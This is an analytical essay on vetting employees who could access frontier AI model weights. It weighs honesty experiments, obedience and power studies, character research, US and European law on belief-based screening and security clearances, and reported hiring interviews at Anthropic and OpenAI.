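The usual measure of honesty is a dice task that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi developed with Swiss students. Each student rolled a die in private and was paid according to the number they reported. About 35% reported the number that paid best, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Individual liars can't be identified, but if every liar claimed the top prize, these figures imply that about 22% of the group would have claimed it whatever they rolled.

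Comparing individuals takes more rolls. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, had Danish students play 40 rounds online. In each round the student thought of a number from 1 to 6, saw the die land, and only then reported the number they had thought of. A correct guess paid two kroner, about 33 US cents. Honest players guess right one time in six on average. If a player lies in a share θ of the rounds, always to claim a win, then the number of wins they report, Y, gives an estimate of θ:

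$$\hat\theta = \frac{6}{5}\left(\frac{Y}{40} - \frac{1}{6}\right)$$

A student who claims 20 correct guesses has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. But about one honest player in a hundred will guess 13 or more correctly by luck, and the formula will assign that player a cheat rate of at least 19%. The task is therefore better for comparing groups than for deciding whether a particular person cheated.

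### Who wants a government job?

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that students in India who cheated on the dice task were more likely to want to work for the government. They asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times and paid them half a rupee for every point they reported. Honest students would average 147 points. The median student reported 164, and about a third reported totals that an honest student would reach roughly one time in a hundred. Students above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. That estimate is imprecise, but an analysis using the full range of scores gave a clearer result in the same direction.

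Hanna and Wang also tested whether the dice game predicted behavior outside the laboratory. They gave it to 165 government nurses, whom they had to pay in sweets, at clinics where inspectors had been making surprise visits for two years. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent on a day they were paid for. Their scores didn't predict whether the clinic's doctor turned up, so the scores probably weren't just a sign of a badly run clinic. Answers to direct questions about bribery and success at work predicted neither the nurses' absences nor their dice scores.

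Wang told The Harvard Crimson (*Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service*, 2013) that the results would not necessarily apply outside India, and Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark. They tested 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen, who cheated 42% of the time on average. Those who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The gap is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped widely in how much they cheated.

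Pay may explain part of the difference between the countries. Danish graduates in these subjects start on about 5,000 kroner a month less in government than in private firms, while many developing countries pay officials more than private employers do. The Danish students who cheated more also tended to care more about pay and give less to charity, and those two differences accounted for about 30% of the gap. When the researchers asked students to choose between jobs at various salaries, the gap narrowed as government pay rose, and reversed once the government job paid 10,000 kroner more than the private one. These choices were hypothetical, and the researchers could not vary how easy it was to profit from corruption, which may matter as much as salary.

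The dice game would work as an entrance test only until applicants heard about it, because a spy who wants access to model weights can easily forgo a few dollars. It would also reject many people. The researchers estimated that only about one in six Danish students almost never cheated, and most of the rest would presumably make good civil servants.

### Changing the advertisement

Employers can influence who applies without testing anyone's honesty. When the Zambian government was recruiting community health workers in 2010, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned each of 48 districts one of two recruitment posters (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). One poster promoted serving the community, and the other promoted career prospects in the health service. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so later differences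 in work between the two groups should reflect who had applied.

Officials had worried that the career poster would attract ambitious people who cared less about their neighbours. Among the 1,585 applicants who came to interview, the career group had better exam results and a slightly lower average score for public spirit (2.34 against 2.51), although the difference in public spirit could be due to chance. Local panels mostly chose people with good exam results, and those they chose averaged 2.55 for public spirit under both posters. According to the researchers, able people have better-paid alternatives, so those who apply for village health work tend to care about it.

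The career recruits made 29% more household visits over 18 months, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served. The measured traits that best predicted performance explained only 44% of the difference in visits. The posters had apparently attracted people who also differed in ways that the researchers hadn't measured, and that an interviewer with the same information would have missed.

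In 2011 the Mexican government hired agents to work in poor and often violent districts, and Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, randomly assigned a monthly wage of 5,000 or 3,750 pesos to each of 106 recruitment sites. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and previous earnings, who also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. It had no detectable effect on integrity scores. This seems to contradict the Danish result, but the Mexican scores came from questionnaires, which job applicants can fake. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* notes that the study didn't track how well the recruits worked.

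Ashraf and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the prospect of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying to a charity. So the effect of pay seems to depend on the job and on applicants' other options. An AI company can't assume that its salaries attract dishonest people, or that cutting pay would deter them.

Still, every employer has to set pay and write job advertisements, and both influence who applies even if nobody looks into applicants' beliefs. This makes recruitment much easier to defend than a values interview, since nobody is refused for an opinion. A company could state prominently that it logs all access to model weights and requires two people for dangerous actions. This might deter people hoping to profit from a theft, though none of these studies tested such a message.

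### Hurry, orders and power

Selection helps only if the people selected go on behaving well. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent theology students to another building to give a short talk, some on the parable of the Good Samaritan and others on an unrelated subject. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped at the roadside. According to Stanford SPARQ's *Take Time Be Good Samaritan*, 63% of unhurried students stopped, compared with only 10% of those who believed they were late.

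The study became famous for finding that the topic of the talk made no significant difference, but its 40 students were too few to rule out a large effect. About half of those due to speak on the parable stopped, compared with fewer than a third of the others. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that the data didn't justify concluding that the topic had no effect. The evidence for an effect of hurry is stronger, although it also comes from very few people.

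Stanley Milgram's obedience studies at Yale in the early 1960s are more troubling. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth went that far. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, 10% continued to the last switch.

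Later critics found serious problems. The psychologist Gina Perry found in Milgram's archive that the experimenter had often departed from his script to press people harder. Only a little over half of the volunteers said afterwards that they had fully believed the shocks were real, and in a 2020 reanalysis Perry and colleagues found that the believers were more likely to have disobeyed. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers complied because they thought they were helping science, not out of blind obedience. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the study but stopped it at 150 volts, where the victim first demands to be let out. At that point 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's original. The basic result therefore holds up reasonably well, at least up to 150 volts, though its meaning is still disputed.

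Laurent Bègue and colleagues later studied 66 people who had taken part in a French version of Milgram's experiment, staged as a television game show. The more agreeable and conscientious people had given stronger shocks. The study was small, but it suggests that conscientiousness, one of the traits employers most want, may be a drawback when the order comes from a chief executive who is misusing a model. Milgram's version with the two refusing volunteers suggests that an employee may find it much easier to refuse an improper order after seeing a colleague refuse. A company might therefore gain more from making dissent safe than from hiring people who seem principled.

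Power can tempt people to behave badly even when nobody orders them to. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues put people in charge of a group's money in a series of games. Leaders could share the money fairly or take more for themselves, which shrank the total. In the first study, of 478 people, leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more followers and when they had more freedom to decide. In the second study, the researchers measured the personalities of 240 people, then followed them over repeated decisions. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

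*Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) reports further experiments in which power increased selfish behaviour, including outside the setting in which people held the power. But Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. If that is right, vetting leaders for character has some value. The Lausanne result is a reason to keep checking them after they take charge, but few companies check their executives at all.

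### Does anyone have an honest character?

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality traits predict behaviour poorly, since the correlation between a trait score and what people did in a particular situation seldom rose above about 0.3. He drew on work by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who in the 1920s had given thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated on one test was only a little more likely to cheat on a different kind of test, and the average correlation was about 0.23.

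The philosopher John Doris went further in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that most people don't have general virtues such as honesty, but much narrower dispositions. Someone may, for instance, be reliably honest about expenses and reliably lie to a spouse. If Doris is right, a vetter who collects evidence of honesty in one part of a person's life may learn very little about what that person would do alone with the model weights.

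One reply is that situations look almost as weak as traits when judged by the same standard. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effects of the situation in the classic experiments, including Milgram's and the Good Samaritan study, were equivalent to correlations of about 0.36 to 0.42, hardly more than Mischel's ceiling for traits. Philosophers who defend virtue add that Aristotle thought real virtue was rare, so the failure of most volunteers doesn't prove that nobody has it. That may save the theory, but an employer with 3,000 posts to fill would probably struggle to find enough virtuous people.

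The reply that matters most for vetting came from Seymour Epstein, who showed in 1979 that traits predict people's average behaviour over many occasions much better than single acts. Let r be the correlation between any two acts. The average of n observed acts then has these correlations with later behaviour:

$$\text{with the average of } n \text{ later acts: } \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r} \qquad \text{with one later act: } \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}$$

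With Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23 for r, the results are:

| Acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many later acts | Correlation with one later act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Mischel and Epstein can therefore both be right. Some people behave honestly much more often than others, and someone who watches them for long enough can tell who they are. But even then, the correlation between the prediction and any single act can't exceed the square root of r, which is 0.48 here. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the 3,000-person company, a test with that correlation would catch about two of the three harmful employees while flagging a tenth of the staff. Even that would require knowing exactly how honest each person generally is, which no vetter does.

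Copying a set of model weights might take only one act. Long-running espionage like Ana Montes's takes hundreds, so a person's general level of honesty might predict it better than it predicts a single theft. In either case, the table supports relying on long observation over a single interview. Colleagues who have worked with someone for two years have seen that person under deadlines, after mistakes and in arguments, while an interviewer has heard an hour of rehearsed answers. Doris would object that all those acts took place in an office, mostly in front of other people. That objection is fair, and an employer can only partly address it, for example by paying attention to how people behave when they don't expect to be checked.

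### From clinics to model weights

Students and health workers are poor substitutes for people who control dangerous technology. An Indian student could earn at most 126 rupees, less than three dollars, from the dice, and cheating hurt nobody. Many people who would cheat at dice would never steal a weapon design. The reverse is also possible. Theodore Hall and Montes acted from conviction, and nothing suggests that either would have cheated a researcher for a small sum.

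The nurses' absences were misconduct that harmed people, but they were common, and a clinic can keep running without one nurse. No hostile intelligence service was trying to place someone among the recruits in Zambia and Mexico. Just over half of the qualified Zambians had been out of work or working unpaid during the previous year. A leading AI researcher can usually choose among several very well-paid jobs, so a poster that changes who applies in rural Zambia may have no effect in San Francisco.

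The findings about situations probably apply to engineers better than the findings about selection do, since there is no obvious reason engineers would be immune to hurry, authority or power. But a volunteer in Milgram's laboratory had minutes to decide and took orders from a stranger, while an employee whose company is misusing a model may have weeks to think, friends to consult and a career to lose. It is hard to say whether these differences make refusing easier.

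Studies in India and Denmark found opposite results on the same question, so an AI company that wants to know whom its recruitment attracts will have to collect its own data. It could copy the design of the Zambian experiment by randomly varying its advertisements between cities or universities, hiring by the same standards everywhere, and comparing how often each group of hires later broke security rules or reported their own mistakes.

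## What the law permits and what fairness requires

Even with an accurate test of values, a company would need to know whether using it was lawful and fair. In the United States, the law depends on who does the screening. The Constitution's protection of speech and association binds governments, so the leading rulings on belief concern public employers and legislation. Those rulings don't bind a private AI company, but it has to obey a mix of employment and privacy laws.

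### Membership, knowledge and intent

In 1951 Oklahoma required state employees to swear that they had not belonged, in the past five years, to any organisation the US attorney general had listed as subversive or a communist front. Several staff at the state's agricultural college refused. In *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down the oath because it took no account of what a member knew about the organisation. The oath disqualified people who had joined an innocent-looking group and left on discovering who ran it, along with the organisers.

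New York had a similar scheme for teachers. When the private University of Buffalo joined the state university in 1962, its academics had to certify that they weren't communists. Harry Keyishian, an English instructor, refused, and the university did not renew his contract. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that parts of the scheme were too vague for teachers to know what they could be fired for. The majority asked, for example, whether carrying the *Communist Manifesto* in the street would count as advocating anarchy. It also held that the state couldn't dismiss teachers for belonging to the party, even if they knew of its unlawful aims, unless they specifically intended to further those aims. Fifteen years earlier the Court had told New York's teachers that they were free to keep their beliefs and work elsewhere. It now rejected that reasoning,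 because a state can't make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a public job.

Eugene Robel's work had more to do with national security. He was a machinist at a Seattle shipyard and had apparently never hidden that he belonged to the Communist Party. In August 1962 the defence secretary designated the yard a defence facility, where party members could not lawfully work, and a grand jury indicted Robel the next year for staying. He had worked there for more than ten years without incident. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban as "guilt by association alone". The ban covered passive members, members who disagreed with the party's unlawful aims, and jobs that were not sensitive.

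The Court left Congress free to pass a narrower law barring people from sensitive defence posts if they would use their positions for sabotage. It didn't explain how an official would recognise such people. Justice Byron White, dissenting, wrote that some party members might be harmless but many were not, and that telling them apart in advance was extremely difficult. He added that the ban covered only about 1% of the country's industrial establishments.

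White was right about the difficulty. But very few communists were spies, and prosecutors didn't have to show that a member's job gave access to anything worth stealing or sabotaging. A law limited to jobs like Klaus Fuchs's at Los Alamos would have answered much of the majority's objection.

The Court has been more permissive about promises. In *Cole v. Richardson* (1972), it upheld a Massachusetts oath to defend the Constitution and oppose the violent overthrow of the government. It read the oath as a commitment to act lawfully, not as an inquiry into belief. An AI company could similarly ask staff to promise to follow its access rules, whatever they think of its mission.

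### Secret accusers and security clearances

William Greene was general manager of a company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the navy. In 1953 the navy secretary withdrew his access to secrets without a hearing, and the company had to dismiss him. He went from earning $18,000 a year to about $4,400 as a draughtsman. The accusations concerned his former wife's communist friends, the books in their house, a dinner, and visits to the Russian embassy that company executives said were sales calls. At a later hearing, officials read him statements from unnamed acquaintances, one of whom said he repeated communist arguments. Greene couldn't question these people. Members of such hearing boards normally hadn't met the informants and relied on an investigator's summary.

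In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court majority stated the general principle that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must disclose the evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. But the majority decided the case on the narrower ground that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to deny people this protection. According to ClearanceJobs, an executive order then gave most contractors' staff outside the intelligence agencies the right to cross-examine witnesses, with rare exceptions.

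In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court let a naval commander exclude a cook, Rachel Brawner, from a weapons factory without a hearing. Brawner could still work as a cook elsewhere, whereas the engineer in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) had lost his profession.

The most important case for clearances today concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base in Washington state that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal possession of a gun, two earlier convictions missing from his application, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so he lost his. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could check whether the navy had followed the procedure, but not whether it had judged Egan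 correctly. The majority reasoned that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, that granting one is a prediction, and that outsiders without expertise in security can't decide how much risk an agency should accept.

The majority also said that a clearance decision is not a judgement on someone's character. This is hard to reconcile with the current US guidelines, ten of which expressly cite doubts about a person's trustworthiness. Still, an employer does less damage by describing a refusal as a decision about risk than by announcing a defect of character, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Robert Oppenheimer.

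Egan's claim was based on a statute, and the Court had to decide what Congress intended. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, Fisher (2009) argued that officials and scholars have since used the ruling to claim broad and even unchecked powers for the president. Some judges have also extended it. In *Lee v. Garland*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear constitutional claims from a man who had lost his clearance and his job at the FBI, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains. In April 2026 another appeals court ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said his clearance stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

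A trial judge took a different approach after President Trump revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* records that Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation in December 2025. He held that courts may review how the government revokes a clearance, even if they can't second-guess its predictions about security. He also found that Zaid would probably prove retaliation. The government could still revoke the clearance for independent reasons, according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. The government appealed in January 2026.

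In May 2026 the appeals court in Washington heard a related dispute about four law firms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reports that the judges questioned whether the president's orders were a defensible use of his authority over security clearances. *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told them courts couldn't review such orders even if they targeted all Asians or all Catholics. If he is right, an AI company that relied on government clearances would expose its staff to political exclusion that no judge could correct.

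### A private company in California

The First Amendment doesn't bind a private AI company, and federal law doesn't generally forbid one to reject applicants for their politics. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 even withholds its protection from members of the Communist Party. California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, is stricter. Its labour code forbids employers to adopt policies that control employees' political activities or affiliations, and extends that protection to applicants. In 1979 the California Supreme Court held that political activity includes campaigning for a cause, in that case gay rights, as well as party politics.

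A policy of rejecting anyone who has campaigned for a pause in AI development would therefore be legally risky. An applicant who believes a pause would be wise but has never acted on that belief probably has a weaker claim. Because the code refers to policies, applicants may also find it easier to challenge a written values test than one manager's unspoken dislike. That gives employers an unfortunate reason to prefer unstructured interviews, which predict performance less well.

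Other laws restrict particular screening tools:

| Tool | Main rule for a private employer | What the employer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph or voice-stress test | The Employee Polygraph Protection Act (1988) forbids most private employers to ask for one | Use written honesty tests in most states; test a suspect after a specific loss, under strict conditions |
| Clinical personality test | The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids medical examinations before a conditional job offer | Test after the offer, if everyone entering the same kind of job takes the test |
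| Questions about religion | Federal and California law forbid religious discrimination | Ask whether the applicant can do what the job requires |
| Outside investigator's report on character | California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) requires written notice, consent and a right to request a copy | Interview applicants and call referees itself |

Some of these rules cover more than they seem to. The polygraph statute also covers any similar electrical or mechanical device that an employer uses to judge honesty, so it may cover an AI interviewer that scores sincerity from someone's voice. The protection of religion extends to some moral convictions that play the same part in a person's life as religion does. But in 2002 a California appeal court held that veganism was not a religious creed, and a secular conviction about the dangers of AI would probably fail to qualify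 for the same reason.

California has had a dispute much like one an AI company might face. The retailer Target gave applicants for store security jobs a psychological test that included questions about religion and sexual orientation. In 1991 a state appeal court sided with the applicants, citing the labour code and the right to privacy in California's constitution, which private employers must also respect. The parties settled before the state's supreme court decided the case, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

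Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that ICRAA can prevent companies from checking staff for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which reports his testimony, suggests that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and send companies only a recommendation about access. It also suggests that Congress could override the procedural rules in ICRAA and similar laws for defined sensitive AI roles, leaving the protections intact for everyone else.

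Lyons has a point, since telling a foreign agent what investigators know would help the agent's service. But ICRAA's rules on notice and consent already make an exception when an employer suspects someone of wrongdoing, so overriding them would mainly affect people whom nobody suspects yet. Those people are the least likely to be spies, and some of their files will contain mistakes, such as a namesake's job at a Chinese university. Greene's case shows what happens when people can't respond to a secret file. A narrower exemption could let a company withhold sources and methods but still require it to tell the employee the substance of the concern. It could also give an independent reviewer access to everything.

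Under the proposal for government recommendations, courts could treat a private decision as the government's own if officials coerced or strongly encouraged it, and the constitutional limits would then apply. But if judges treated the recommendation like a clearance, they might refuse to examine it at all. Congress could prevent this by writing a right of review into any law that set up the scheme.

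### Dismissal and data in Europe

Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony and was active in the German Communist Party, which was legal. The state made her a permanent official in 1979 and dismissed her in 1987 for breaching her duty of loyalty to the constitution. Nobody had complained about her teaching. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that Germany had violated her freedom of expression and association. The majority accepted that a state may demand loyalty from its officials. But it thought dismissal disproportionate because her post carried no security risk, nobody had shown that she had said anything against the constitution, and she had little chance of teaching elsewhere.

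European human rights law protects employees better than applicants. In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints from two German teachers because it saw their cases as about access to the civil service, which the European Convention on Human Rights does not guarantee. Losing a job usually does more harm than being refused one, so the distinction makes some sense. But it also encourages employers to screen people for their politics before hiring them, when they know least about them.

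The convention binds states, but it also requires them to protect people against some decisions by private employers. The contractor Serco dismissed Arthur Redfearn, a driver in Bradford with a good record, after voters elected him as a councillor for the far-right British National Party. Most of his passengers were of Asian origin. In *Redfearn v. United Kingdom* (2012), the court found by four votes to three that Britain should have given him a way to challenge a dismissal over his political affiliation, though it did not say that he should have won such a challenge.

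British discrimination law covers philosophical beliefs. In 2009 an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change and a moral duty to act on it could qualify. A serious belief about the risks of AI might well meet the same test, so a company could face a claim in London over a vetting question that is lawful in San Francisco.

Data protection law restricts collecting evidence about people's beliefs, even if the employer never acts on it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal political opinions or philosophical beliefs, and Britain has kept the same rule. Explicit consent is an exception, but regulators doubt that someone who needs a job can consent freely. Another exception covers opinions people have plainly made public themselves, though the employer still needs a lawful reason to collect them. In 2022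 the EU's highest court held that the prohibition also covers ordinary data from which someone could infer sensitive facts. It would therefore probably apply to software that scores applicants' ideology from their social media posts.

The regulation also restricts conduct-based vetting. A private employer can't compile criminal records unless national or EU law authorises it. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical and safety purposes. An employer would struggle to justify a sincerity detector for video interviews under either exception.

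### Judging people for what they think

A screen can be lawful and still be unfair to the people it rejects. International human rights law treats the freedom to hold an opinion as absolute but allows limits on how people act on it. One reason is that people have more control over their actions than over what they find convincing. An engineer can decide not to copy a file, but she can't simply decide to believe that her employer's strategy is wise. Defenders of screening can answer that a refused applicant keeps the belief and loses only a job. That answer is weaker in a field with very few employers, because if they all reject the same opinion, anyone who holds it has to hide it to work in the field.

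A rejected applicant also suffers for something they haven't done. Defenders of vetting reply that this isn't punishment, and compare it to quarantine, which restricts innocent people because they might infect others. The comparison is fair, but quarantine is usually short, relies on a reasonably good test, and ideally comes with compensation. A values test might flag 125 sound people for every harmful one, and a medical test with that ratio would not justify quarantine for most diseases. An employer can make the treatment more like quarantine by moving someone who fails the test to other work at the same pay, as reliability programmes for nuclear weapons can do.

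Whether a belief is relevant depends on the job. An engineer's belief that every powerful model should be public matters when deciding whether to let them copy model weights, but not when hiring them for payroll. The employer should be able to explain how the belief could lead to harm in that particular job. Even then, most people who hold it will campaign, write articles or do nothing. The specific intent test in *Keyishian* is useful here because it is about what the person means to do. If an applicant says they would publish the weights if they disagreed with management, the employer has a reason to refuse them that a belief in openness alone would not provide.

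Whoever defines the values that count gains power over everyone else. The US government's 2025 hiring question about the president's priorities measured agreement with whoever held office. An AI company's leaders decide what commitment to safety means, and they could come to treat criticism of their decisions as a lack of commitment. Screening on that basis would remove the employees most likely to refuse an unlawful order. The danger is smaller if the company asks for commitments that also bind its leaders, such as obeying the law, accepting checks by a second person and reporting concealed dangers.

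People who lose access should also get reasons and an appeal. Appeals have corrected mistakes for more than a third of the people who challenged a refusal of access to dangerous pathogens. A general verdict on someone's values is much harder to challenge. An employer could make appeals possible by refusing people only for a fact it can state, or for a recorded answer to a question it asks everyone.

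### Does anyone have a right to the job?

In 1892 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, rejected a complaint from a policeman who had lost his job for political activity. Holmes wrote that the man might have a right to talk politics, but he had "no constitutional right to be a policeman". The Supreme Court has since abandoned that reasoning for ordinary public jobs. The reasoning is much more persuasive when the job would let one person cause a catastrophe. Nobody is entitled to that much power, so an employer who withholds it doesn't deprive the applicant of anything that was already theirs.

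Criminal courts set a high burden of proof, and so acquit people who are probably guilty, because prison is so severe. But an employer with reason to think there is a one-in-ten chance that someone would release a pathogen shouldn't wait for better evidence before keeping that person out of the laboratory.

But that doesn't make every reason for refusal acceptable. Nobody has a right to be a surgeon, yet a hospital that refuses to employ Catholics still wrongs them. The argument also applies to few posts. If 100 of a company's 3,000 staff can copy the model weights, it doesn't justify examining the beliefs of the other 2,900 unless they have some other dangerous access. Nor does it justify shutting someone out of a profession. Keeping an engineer away from the weights is like keeping Brawner out of one factory, but a blacklist shared among AI companies would shut the engineer out of the field,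 as the navy did to Greene.

If nobody has a right to unchecked catastrophic power, neither the chief executive nor the people who write the values test have one. This premise therefore supports limited access and two-person rules at least as strongly as it supports screening. Those controls apply to all staff equally and require no inquiry into beliefs. The argument for screening is strongest when such controls don't yet work, the post is truly dangerous, and the applicant has shown some intention to misuse it. In that case an employer can defensibly refuse the applicant the post, and should offer safer work if it has any.

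### Lawyers and bankers

Some professions already test character. Applicants to become lawyers in the United States must pass a "character and fitness" review, which usually covers crimes, debts, academic misconduct and honesty on the application. In a 1985 study, the legal scholar Deborah Rhode found that state authorities had refused only about 0.2% of applicants in 1982 and that their decisions were inconsistent. One Michigan committee refused to certify someone who had broken the fishing licence law ten years earlier, while other committees in the state admitted people convicted of child molestation and of conspiring to bomb a public building. When Rhode revisited the subject in 2018, she still found the process inconsistent and poor at predicting misconduct.

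Leslie Levin and colleagues compared Connecticut lawyers' bar application files with their later disciplinary records to see whether the files predicted discipline. Some disclosures, such as debt problems, were associated with a higher risk, but most lawyers who had made them were never disciplined. The study covered only applicants who were admitted, so it can't show what the rejected applicants would have done.

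Two cases from Illinois show the difficulty of refusing people admission to the bar for their opinions. In 1950 George Anastaplo told the bar's character committee that people have a right to overthrow a tyrannical government, as the Declaration of Independence says. He then refused on principle to say whether he was a communist, although nobody had evidence that he was. The Supreme Court upheld his rejection five to four in 1961, and Illinois never admitted him. He spent his career as a respected teacher. In 1999 the state refused to admit Matthew Hale, the leader of a white supremacist group, largely because of his active commitment to racial hatred. Five years later a jury convicted him of soliciting the murder of a federal judge. The committee seems to have been right about Hale, but it could judge him on years of public devotion to his cause, rather than only on an answer to a question,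 as with Anastaplo.

Under *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), any requirement for admission to the bar must have a rational connection with fitness to practise law. Rudolph Schware had left the Communist Party about 17 years before the ruling and had behaved well since, so the Supreme Court held that New Mexico couldn't use his past to keep him from taking its bar exam.

The test used in finance focuses more on conduct. In Britain, people in important posts must be "fit and proper", which means honest, competent and financially sound. Firms reassess many of these people every year and must obtain references covering the previous six years. Political views are not among the criteria. In 2021 a tribunal upheld a ban on a financial adviser convicted of a sexual offence against a child, but relied heavily on his failure to be open with the regulator. It criticised the regulator for not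 explaining clearly how the offence itself bore on his work.

Nobody has shown that "fit and proper" checks accurately predict who will commit fraud, and plenty of bankers have passed them and later committed it. Their advantage is that they apply even to a bank's chief executive, who needs a regulator's approval before starting and can later lose it. In 2023 Britain's financial regulator banned Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, from senior posts for approving a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley knew the accusation, could dispute the evidence, and took the case to an independent tribunal, which upheld the ban in 2025.

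## How frontier AI companies and governments screen staff now

A frontier AI company can appoint anyone it likes to any post, whereas a bank in Britain needs a regulator's approval for its chief executive. Each AI company designs its own screening and publishes little about it, so most of what outsiders know in late 2026 comes from job advertisements, a securities filing, court papers and unnamed employees.

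### Anthropic's culture interview

Everyone who applies to Anthropic has a culture interview. Its president, Daniela Amodei, confirmed this in a video from about 2024, adding that the company had held them "since day one". Accounts of what happens in the interview are less certain because they come from Axios' *Scoop*, published in August 2026, which relies mostly on unnamed people. They said the interviewer is an employee nominated for the task. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that cost revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, which would explain the difference. Interviewers also ask applicants about a moral quandary they have faced and how they dealt with it.

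The question about shares seems fairly new. Two former employees told Axios that it wasn't part of the interview in their time, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, show applicants getting it in 2025. Another unnamed source said the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so staff can now see what such a decision would cost them.

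The best reason to ask staff about their values is that an AI company might one day have to abandon a profitable model for safety reasons, and it would need staff who would accept that. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff forced its board to reverse a decision. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Many of them stood to lose money on a planned share sale, though they had other motives too, including loyalty to Altman and anger that the board wouldn't explain itself.

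The question is a weak test, though. One anonymous applicant wrote on Blind that they told the interviewer they wouldn't be happy to see the stock go to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. This is only one complaint, and the applicant may have failed for other reasons. But hardly anyone would be happy to lose their savings, so an interviewer who marks people down for admitting it favours those who have rehearsed.

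Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies, according to Bloomberg reporting that Axios cites. Aline Lerner, who runs an interview preparation company, told Bloomberg that a few thousand dollars was worth it for a salary $200,000 higher. Much of that coaching is presumably technical. The share question has been in the news, so applicants can prepare for it without paying for help.

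The question about a moral quandary is better because it asks about something the applicant did. An interviewer can press for details and sometimes check them with a referee. The question would work even better as a fixed part of a structured interview.

No frontier AI company appears to have published evidence that answers in these interviews predict how people behave once hired. Anthropic could gather partial evidence by withholding interview scores from managers and, two years later, comparing the scores with employees' violations of access rules and the mistakes they reported themselves.

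### Mission at OpenAI, politics at xAI

OpenAI lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the qualities it looks for in applicants, along with collaboration, communication and openness to feedback. OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes the mission as building safe artificial intelligence that benefits all of humanity. According to the guide, the first calls include questions about applicants' motivations and goals, and the final interviews last four to six hours and focus on their area of expertise. The guide does not mention a separate interview about values.

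A mission that broad would exclude almost nobody, and people who sincerely share it can disagree about what it requires. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He and the managers he criticised evidently all thought they were being faithful to the mission. An interviewer who judges "alignment" has to either take a side in such disputes or assess only how enthusiastic the candidate is about the mission.

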